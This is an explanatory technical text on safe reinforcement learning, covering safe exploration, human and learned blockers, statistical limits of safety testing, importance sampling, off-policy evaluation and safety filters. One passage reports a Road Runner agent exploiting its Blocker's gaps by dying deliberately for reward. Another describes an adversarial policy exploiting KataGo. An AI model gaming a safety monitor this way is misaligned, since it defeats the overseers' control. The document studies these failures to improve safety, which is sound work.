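The algorithms in the Safety Gym experiments were *model-free*, meaning they learned which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict what the actions do. A model-free method can't learn to avoid a dangerous action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The algorithms also kept no record of earlier unsafe events, so they had to keep encountering new ones. Ray and colleagues considered this a fundamental limit and recommended research on methods that keep a memory or learn a model.

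Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had already shown that an agent can keep repeating a forbidden action despite a large penalty. They trained an agent to play the video game Pong and made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. The penalty for entering it was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time but never stopped entering it completely, whereas an ideal learner would have stopped after a few entries.

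To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered the game, blocked it from the zone, and counted how often it tried to enter. The table lists attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its preferred action | 0.079 | 0 |

Saunders and colleagues blame these attempts on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Random exploration was not the main cause, since the agent made more attempts even when it acted without randomness, as long as it was still learning.

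In this game, at least, a frozen policy was safer than one that kept learning. Storing past experience can reduce forgetting, but an unsafe event still has to happen once before the agent can remember it.

### Acting only where the model is sure

A system that can predict the results of its actions may be able to avoid a danger it has never encountered. Saunders and colleagues compare this to how chemists know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. The system also needs a reliable estimate of how wrong each prediction could be, because a confident but wrong prediction is worse than no prediction.

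Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, showed how to use such estimates. They describe the system as

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ),

where x is the state, u is the action, h is a model that engineers derive from physics, and g is that model's unknown error. For a pole balanced on its end, the state is the pole's angle and speed. The program fits a statistical model to measurements of the real system. For any state and action, this model gives a predicted next state, μ(x, u), and an uncertainty, σ(x, u), which is small near past measurements and larger far from them.

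The test of safety comes from control theory. A *Lyapunov function*, v, assigns every state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice. If every step from the region where v is at most some value c lowers v, a system that starts in that region never leaves it and eventually reaches the goal, like a marble settling in a bowl.

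Since the real next state is uncertain, Berkenkamp and colleagues require even the most pessimistic plausible prediction to lower v:

v(μ(x, u)) + L β σ(x, u) < v(x).

Here β sets how cautious the error bound is, and L limits how fast v can change between nearby states. Suppose v is 10 now and the model predicts 9.2 after the next step. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.5, the worst case is 9.7 and the action passes. If it could be wrong by 1, the worst case is 10.2 and the action fails, at least until more measurements shrink the uncertainty.

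The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a policy that is known to be safe in a small region.
2. Find the policy that passes the test over the largest region, and adopt it.
3. Inside that region, try an action whose result would be informative and whose worst plausible result is still inside.
4. Add the measurement to the model and repeat from step 2.

In one illustrative run, the region reached its largest possible size after 30 trials without a failure. The method also improved a neural-network policy for a simulated pole without the pole ever falling.

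Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the region is safe with high probability, under several assumptions. Engineers must supply the first safe policy and a Lyapunov function. The error bound must hold for all states and actions at once, including those the system has never visited. A small change in state or action must also never cause a sudden jump in the system's response. This last assumption fits poorly when a robot's foot strikes the floor. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because without them engineers could infer nothing about other states from data on safe ones.

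The calculation also becomes impractical for complex machines, because the program checks the condition at every point on a grid of states, adding a small margin to cover the gaps between points. With 100 values per variable, the pole's two variables make 10,000 grid points, while a four-legged robot's 12 joint angles and 12 joint speeds would make 10⁴⁸.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, applied error bounds to whole planned paths instead of single steps. Each plan must also end in a region where a safe action is available, so the system never runs out of safe choices. They tested the method on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. Vignola and colleagues object that such planners must solve an optimisation problem at every time step, which takes a lot of computing.

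### Thirty models and a race car

Vignola and colleagues returned to constrained reinforcement learning, with its limit d on expected cost per episode, but they required every policy used during learning to meet the limit. Ideally, the program would check each policy against the worst of all the models that fit the data, but that calculation is usually intractable. Their method, published in May 2026, draws M models at random and requires

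J_c(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every model fᵐ, from 1 to M,

where Δ is a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 25, the margin is 2, and three sampled models predict costs of 10, 18 and 27 for some policy. The average is about 18, so a program that looked only at the average would accept the policy. The new method rejects it, because 27 is over 23. As data arrive, the program corrects any model whose predictions have become implausible, and it may accept the same policy later.

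The program must also explore, so in each episode its policy has to pass through enough states and actions where the model is uncertain. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, and learning stops once no safe policy can meet it. Many earlier methods instead add an exploration bonus to the reward, and somebody has to tune the size of that bonus.

The guarantee requires a starting model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that would be safe under every model within that limit. If the starting model comes from a simulator, the error limit has to cover the sim-to-real gap. Under these and some technical conditions, Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used during learning meets the cost limit. Learning also ends after a finite number of episodes, with a policy close to the best that can be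 reached through a series of safe changes. The method may never find a better policy if reaching it would require using unsafe ones along the way.

The proof needs enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. With D state variables, an error limit B and a permitted failure probability δ for this step, the required number is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−D (B²/2 + φ))),

where φ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 3, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 models, and one with four needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative, and used 30 models in their simulated tests.

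The tasks in those tests were swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The method stayed within the cost limit throughout training and came close to the best possible return, over five random seeds. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks, which is good evidence that checking many models helps. The main experiments don't test the proof, because they used far fewer models than the formula requires and a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover. In a separate comparison, the sampling method from the proof also produced no violations, again with 30 models.

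Vignola and colleagues then tried a version of the method on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times a second despite delays in the steering, the motor and the cameras that tracked the car. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. Over three seeds, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs while learning.

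This is a case of learning on hardware without exceeding a safety limit, but the proof does not apply to it. The car has too many variables for the statistical model in the theory, so Vignola and colleagues used a set of neural networks instead and call this version a heuristic. The initial policy came from recordings of the real car, collected without the method's protection. The method also assumes that people return the system to its starting position after each episode, which would be hard to arrange on a power grid. Because the limit applies to expected cost, it permits an occasional very bad episode.

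### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues needed neither a model of the system nor a safe starting policy. They had a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions, much as a driving instructor does:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person decides whether it would be catastrophic.
2. If it would be, the person substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty.
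3. The program records every decision the person makes.
4. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate those decisions.
5. The Blocker replaces the person and watches the agent from then on.

They tested this on three video games, with two of the researchers as the human overseers. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents played well and caused no catastrophes, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Without retraining, the Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

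In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent could die at the right moment to repeat part of an easy level and collect more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it. The Blocker's training data probably contained too few examples like this for it to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels, which reduced deaths from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000. This was a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but it did not eliminate deaths.

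The agent tried many actions and repeated those that earned reward, so it was likely to keep exploiting any Blocker mistake that increased its reward, even though it was not trying to deceive the Blocker. A Blocker that passes a test on the early agent's behaviour may therefore fail later, when the agent behaves differently.

The larger obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

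C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per decision, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of decisions the person must watch to see one such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about four and a half hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. A safer agent therefore makes the Blocker more expensive to train.

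Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch an agent learn the game Montezuma's Revenge for at least a year, because the agent might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from. They suggest having the agent look for catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, or calling the person only when danger is near. But the program that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger, and recognizing every new danger is nearly as hard as blocking it.

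The experiments were also easier than most real work in two ways. The researchers slowed the games down so that a person could keep up, whereas a moving car has to be supervised in real time. They chose catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. When an operator sees a power grid failing, it may be too late to prevent the failure because the decisive error came earlier.

People still supervise robots that learn on hardware. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes systems in which a person takes over when the robot does something unsafe or unproductive, and the robot then learns from the correction. In most of them, the operator has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. In UniIntervene++, a second learning program decides when to step in and makes the correction. This reduces the operator's work, but a person still has to be there as a backstop.

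### Documentation before training continues

All these methods require someone to recognise harm, or define a cost function that measures it, before training starts. This is harder for a new language model, whose abilities may change during training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the security of the research environments. The company also put its largest planned run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. This resembles gradually widening a safe region, but without a proven bound on how far the larger model might differ from the smaller ones.

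On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

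According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI's proposed guidelines would have several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the safety argument for a training run. Each of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for training would also be accountable for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account.

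The proposal takes a requirement that engineers usually set before deployment and applies it to training. This makes sense if a system can do harm while it is still learning, but the documentation is only as reliable as the evidence in it. Under these guidelines, the reviewers also work for the company that wants the training run to continue.

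## How much testing would show that a policy is safe

The most direct evidence that a policy is safe is a record of trials in which it did not fail. The rarer failures must be, the longer that record has to be, and for the failure rates that safety-critical industries expect, it can exceed any practical test programme.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a policy fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs enough trials that a policy with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

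(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

A hundred episodes without a failure support a claim that the policy fails in no more than about 3 per cent of episodes. Showing that a failure rate is within the limit for Sizewell B's shutdown software, one failure per 10,000 demands, would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

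The 95 per cent figure means that the test would catch a policy with failure rate p at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this particular policy is safe, which also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test.

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learning policies whose inner workings the tester cannot see. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any number of trials and failures. The usual textbook approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. If a policy succeeds in all 20 trials, for example, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the policy can never fail.

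### Road deaths and aircraft failures

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, it would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

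Deaths during the test raise the requirement:

| Deaths during the test | Trials needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / p | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / p | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / p | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 / p | 964 million |

It takes far less driving to test a policy against the human rates for more frequent events. People have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the formula gives about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash. Measuring a rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

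Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list debate in December 2025, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before anyone allowed mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 cars already has that permission. Both points are sound, since operators of large fleets can measure their safety, as robotaxi companies now do, but the public bears the risk while they collect the data.

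Aviation sets a harder target of one failure per billion hours, for which the formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing alone could not establish such rates. Their example was a system allowed one failure per billion ten-hour missions. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

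Butler and Finelli also examined ways around this problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend. By that extrapolation, one experimental program would reach the target only after engineers had removed 23 faults, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Another is to combine several separately written programs. This relies on the programs rarely failing together, and showing that such failures are rare enough would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

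Running tests faster than real time helps most with systems that make decisions infrequently. If testing each decision takes a tenth of a second, a system that makes one decision a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. A controller that decides every five minutes, like the one for the chiller plants, would need about 380 years, and a system that makes ten decisions a second would need 1.14 million years. The estimate for the chiller controller is also optimistic, because it treats each decision as an independent trial, whereas a chiller's state depends on its earlier settings.

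### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, that the test conditions are representative of deployment, and that trials are independent. Driving 275 million miles on dry motorways provides almost no evidence about how safely a car drives in snow. Steps within one episode are not independent trials, since one bad state can affect all the steps that follow.

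Strigini accepts that the assumptions are normally wrong but still considers the calculation useful because it describes the best case. If a developer has too few miles to support a claim even when every mile counts as evidence, those miles will not support it under realistic conditions either.

Engineers seldom start from complete ignorance, however. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how much earlier evidence can change the answer. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that a car's death rate is at most ε, which is a hundred times lower than the human rate p. The assessor has no firm view of what the rate would be otherwise. The most pessimistic belief that fits puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate only just above p, because such a car would be hard to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles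 without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are about

(θ / (1 − θ)) × exp((p − ε) n),

and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1.

With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to slightly more than double, which takes 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The standard figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

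Starting with 90 per cent confidence reduces the testing needed only if the assessor can justify that figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple, separately verified safety systems could provide some of that confidence, and formal proof is another possible source. They also acknowledge that most established ways of checking a design cannot be used with machine learning, so the 90 per cent is hard to justify for a learned policy without such protection.

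### Why retraining weakens the evidence

A policy's clean record does not carry over to a retrained version, because retraining meant to improve one behaviour can damage another, as the Pong agent's forgetting showed.

Zhao and colleagues calculate what this costs. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above, and engineers then release a new version. The further miles required depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

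| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident in how the new version compares with the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The assessor had stronger grounds for believing that the old version was very safe, and a one-in-five doubt about the comparison matters a great deal when the claim concerns a rate as low as one death in 92 million miles.

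Changed surroundings cause a similar loss. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through a winter and must now be shown to be safe in summer. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones in their example, and further winter driving adds less and less. They hold the software fixed and leave changes to it for future work, but they name retraining as another reason to doubt old evidence.

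The chiller controller retrained every day and made 288 decisions a day. Even if each decision counted as an independent trial, a day without failures would show only that the current policy fails in at most about 1 per cent of decisions. To build a longer record, engineers must either freeze the policy or find a reason to believe that each update leaves it at least as safe.

### Making rare failures appear sooner

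Testers can save time by choosing dangerous situations on purpose. This distorts the failure rate, but they can correct it with a method called *importance sampling*. If situation x occurs with probability P(x) in normal use and Q(x) in the test, each failure counts as

W(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

failures instead of one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

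Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the policy crashes in one of every 1,000 cut-ins. These crashes then occur on one trip in 10 million. If testers stage a sharp cut-in on half of all test trips, they see a crash about every 2,000 trips. Cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in these tests as in normal driving, so testers count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of one in 10 million trips.

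The correction gives the right failure rate on average only if the test includes every kind of situation that can cause a failure. Including one very rarely is nearly as bad as leaving it out, because most test programmes will miss it and underestimate the failure rate, while a few will hit it and greatly overestimate the rate.

The practical difficulty is knowing which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used records from early in the policy's training, when it failed often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition, then concentrated their tests on the conditions with the highest predicted chance.

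The method was tested on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the search's median result across five policies, and the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
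| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the 300,000 used to train it. A developer who tested it for fewer episodes could easily conclude that it never fell. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid policies by random testing, 36 showed no failures by the end, so the tests could not help them choose among those 36.

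The gains are much smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the policy can fail. The method also relies on the finished policy failing in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old faults but introduces a new one, the predictor may direct testers away from it. Simply replaying the situations in which earlier policies failed works even less well. In one humanoid experiment, it found no failures, although the policy could still fall.

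### Superhuman play with a hidden weakness

A policy can perform very well on average and still have a serious fault. Go programs trained by reinforcement learning play far better than any human, but researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest, and it won nearly every game. Amateurs could beat this opponent. It defeated KataGo by drawing it into an unusual encircling pattern that KataGo misjudged, and a human player later learned to do the same.

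Millions of games against normal opponents had not removed this weakness, because normal opponents hardly ever create the pattern. A tester who weighted each defeat by how often it arises in ordinary play would correctly report a tiny failure rate, but that rate no longer applies once someone looks for the weakness on purpose. A power grid operator therefore needs both an estimate of failures under ordinary conditions and a separate search for failures an attacker could cause.

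### Accelerated driving tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to test autonomous vehicles in simulated traffic. The simulated cars normally follow a model of human driving built from records of real traffic. At selected moments, a learned policy makes one of them do something awkward, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Importance weights then correct the measured crash rate for these added manoeuvres.

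Training a policy to cause crashes is hard because most driving is uneventful and the policy learns nothing from it. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the policy learned to cause crashes where ordinary reinforcement learning had failed.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within about 30 per cent.

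| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

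On the two tracks, a real car drove among virtual ones that the researchers inserted into what it perceived. They did not run a comparison with ordinary traffic there, because it would have required 25 million drives. In the 400-metre simulation, they ran both methods, and the crash rates agreed after correction. Before correction, the adversarial traffic caused crashes in about 0.3 per cent of tests, some 20,000 times the natural rate.

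A speed-up of 1,000 would cut 3 billion hours to 3 million, which would still take one unit over 300 years. A speed-up of 100,000 would cut the time to about three and a half years. But these gains apply only to the situations in the model. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather for later work. If fog causes the worst crashes, tests that vary only traffic and road shape will miss them, however many are run.

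*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) rates each manoeuvre by multiplying how often human drivers make it by the estimated chance that it causes a crash. It estimates that chance using a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test. If a learned policy fails where a human would cope, it might therefore take many more tests to find the fault.

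Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. It showed 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. A short test can reveal a crash rate this high, but showing that a good system is safe takes much longer.

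Staged scenarios also don't show testers when they can stop. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that covering every scenario on a list does not reveal the remaining risk unless testers also know how often each one occurs. The faults that staged tests find may matter little. In a classic study of large IBM systems, more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often, so neither kind of testing is always better. If the scenarios run in a simulator, its inaccuracies add an unknown error to the result.

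Researchers have also used the search for dangerous situations to improve the policy. In June 2026, Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, described a method with four steps:

1. Train a policy, run it 1,000 times, and record which runs break the safety rules.
2. From these runs, draw a strict boundary around the states that look clearly safe and a looser one around those that may be safe.
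3. Use a generative model to find states between the two boundaries, and train the policy further from starting points that lead there.
4. Run the policy again and recalculate the lower and upper bounds on its probability of breaking the rules.

For a simulated four-legged robot, the extra training narrowed the bounds on the share of runs that break the safety rules from 11–41 per cent to 9–18 per cent. For a cart balancing a pole, it narrowed them from 21–48 per cent to 10–15 per cent. Ordinary further training left the bounds much wider. This is useful progress, but a guarantee that a robot breaks its safety rules in no more than 18 per cent of runs is far too weak for a safety-critical system.

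Prashant and Easwaran allow a 0.1 per cent chance of error. At that level, the basic formula for trials without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of −ln(0.001) / 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent, after 1,000 runs. Even a perfect policy would need more runs to show a lower rate. Their guarantee also assumes that the policy will meet the same distribution of situations in use as in the test.

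### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

In medicine, even one deliberate failure may be unacceptable. Researchers therefore often turn to off-policy evaluation, using records of past patients. The standard method again uses importance weights, but researchers can't choose the test cases because they have already happened.

Let b(a | s) be the probability that clinicians choose action a for a patient in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that the new policy would. The weight of a patient's record is the product, over all the decisions, of

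π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

The estimate is the average, across patients, of each patient's return multiplied by this weight. Treatment sequences count for more if the new policy would choose them more often than the clinicians did.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular action, and clinicians choose that action half the time. Each agreement multiplies a record's weight by 1 / 0.5 = 2, and a single disagreement reduces it to zero. Over 20 decisions, only one record in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, matches the policy throughout, and that record has a weight of 1,048,576.

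The estimate is still correct on average, but only over an enormous number of hypothetical repetitions. A set of 10,000 hospital records would have about a 1 per cent chance of including even one that counted. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps a single record from producing an absurdly large estimate, but if only one record counts, the estimate is just that patient's outcome.

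The number of usable records depends strongly on how often the new policy agrees with existing practice. If they agree on 90 per cent of decisions, only about 12 per cent of records match the new policy across 20 decisions, so about 1,200 of 10,000 records are usable. Off-policy evaluation therefore works best for small changes to existing practice. Researchers can also fit a model that predicts the results of treatments that patients did not receive. This uses more of the data but makes the estimate depend on the model.

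### The sepsis policy

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy that learned from hospital records to recommend doses of both.

The researchers divided patients' conditions into 750 states and combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor to give 25 possible actions. The policy chose an action every four hours, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. It learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions, and the researchers evaluated it on about 79,000 from other American hospitals. Its estimated value was higher than that of the clinicians' treatment. Patients also died least often when the doses they received matched the policy's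 recommendations.

A patient followed for three days has 18 such decisions. If clinicians had agreed with the policy half the time, fewer than one of the 79,000 admissions would be expected to match the policy at every decision. The real agreement varied, and the estimation method was less strict than requiring a full match, but the example shows why a large database can contain little information about a new treatment plan.

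The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations is weaker evidence than it looks. Very ill patients often need unusual doses and often die. If the policy tends to recommend moderate doses, less ill patients will receive matching doses more often and survive more often, even if the policy's advice is no better than the doctors' decisions. Researchers can adjust for the severity shown in the records, but not for signs of illness that doctors noticed and didn't write down.

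Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatment the policy recommended for individual patients and disputed the claim that it had learned the best strategy. In general guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) urged researchers to check whether the data include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients actually contribute to an estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Komorowski co-wrote the guidelines, so these concerns did not come only from opponents of the work.

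In 2022, Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and compared the policy's decisions with those of clinicians. The policy made fewer hazardous decisions in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth, and retraining it with an altered reward made it safer still. This comparison tests for specific dangers that doctors can recognise, which an average return cannot show, but the study relied on past records. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors written cases and found that AI recommendations influenced the doses they prescribed. Neither study measured whether following the advice helped patients.

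A randomised trial of manageable size could measure whether the policy reduces deaths from sepsis, because such deaths are common. Researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20 to 18 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That trial would be too small to measure rare harm reliably. If the policy recommended a fatal dose for one patient in 10,000, a group of 6,000 would more likely than not contain no such death.

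## Safety filters and formal verification around a learned policy

Testing alone usually can't show that a learned policy fails rarely enough, so engineers can place a simpler safety filter between the policy and the machine. The filter either allows or replaces each action the policy proposes. The argument for safety then rests mainly on the filter, which has to be simple enough for people to check. Engineers can also retrain the policy without redoing that argument from scratch.

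For example, a cart rolling at 4 metres per second (m/s) towards a wall 5 m away can brake at 2 m/s². It needs v² / (2 × 2) = 4 m to stop, which leaves 1 m of margin.

### Shields computed from a discrete model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how a program can compute a filter from two inputs. One is a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The other is a simplified model of how actions change the state. For a rule of the form "never enter a bad state", the calculation works as follows:

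1. Start with all the states that do not break the rule.
2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.
4. In operation, block every action that could lead outside the remaining set.

Suppose the cart chooses once a second whether to brake, hold its speed or speed up. Braking and speeding up change its speed by 2 m/s, and its top speed is 4 m/s. If the cart is 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, a second of braking brings it right up to the wall at 2 m/s, where every action ends in a crash. The calculation therefore removes the state at the wall in its first round and the state 3 m away in its second. At 5 m and 4 m/s, holding speed would leave the cart 1 m from the wall at 4 m/s, which is also a removed state, so the shield permits only braking.

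The shield does not depend on how the policy works or how it learned. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback is that somebody must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

### Control barrier functions

For a system with continuous positions and speeds, engineers can often write the margin as a formula instead of listing states. A *control barrier function*, h, is positive or zero in safe states and negative elsewhere. For the cart it is the distance to the wall, D, minus the stopping distance:

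h = D − v²/4 = 5 − 4 = 1.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition for a controller that acts at regular intervals as

h(next state) ≥ ρ h(present state),

where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction at each step, so it never falls below zero.

If the cart chooses an acceleration a every 0.1 seconds, its next speed is 4 + 0.1a and its next distance is 4.6 − 0.005a. Putting these into the formula gives

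h(next state) = 0.6 − 0.205a − 0.0025a².

Full braking keeps the margin at 1 m, holding the speed reduces it to 0.6 m, and accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces it to 0.18 m. The permitted accelerations depend on ρ:

| ρ | Margin required after the step | Permitted accelerations (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | −2 to 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | −2 to 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 m | −2 to −1.49 |
| 1 | 1 m | −2 only |

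The filter then executes the permitted action closest to the proposed one. When ρ is 0.5, a proposed acceleration of 0.3 is unchanged, and a proposed acceleration of 2 becomes 0.48.

Engineers also write the condition in continuous time, as dh/dt ≥ −αh. For the cart this gives a ≤ (α − 4)/2, so α = 5 allows accelerations up to 0.5. The matching value of ρ is 1 − 0.1α = 0.5, for which the exact limit was 0.48. The limits differ slightly because the cart keeps moving between decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the discrete-time version as more natural for learned policies, which act at sampled times.

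### Switching to a backup controller

A designer can also let the policy act freely and hand control to a trusted backup only when necessary. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over instead. Engineers often call this a Simplex architecture.

For the cart, the backup might be full braking. A proposed acceleration of 2.8 passes the check because the cart could still stop after it. A proposal of 3 fails, so the cart brakes at 2 m/s², whereas the barrier filter with ρ = 0 would have reduced the proposal to 2.83.

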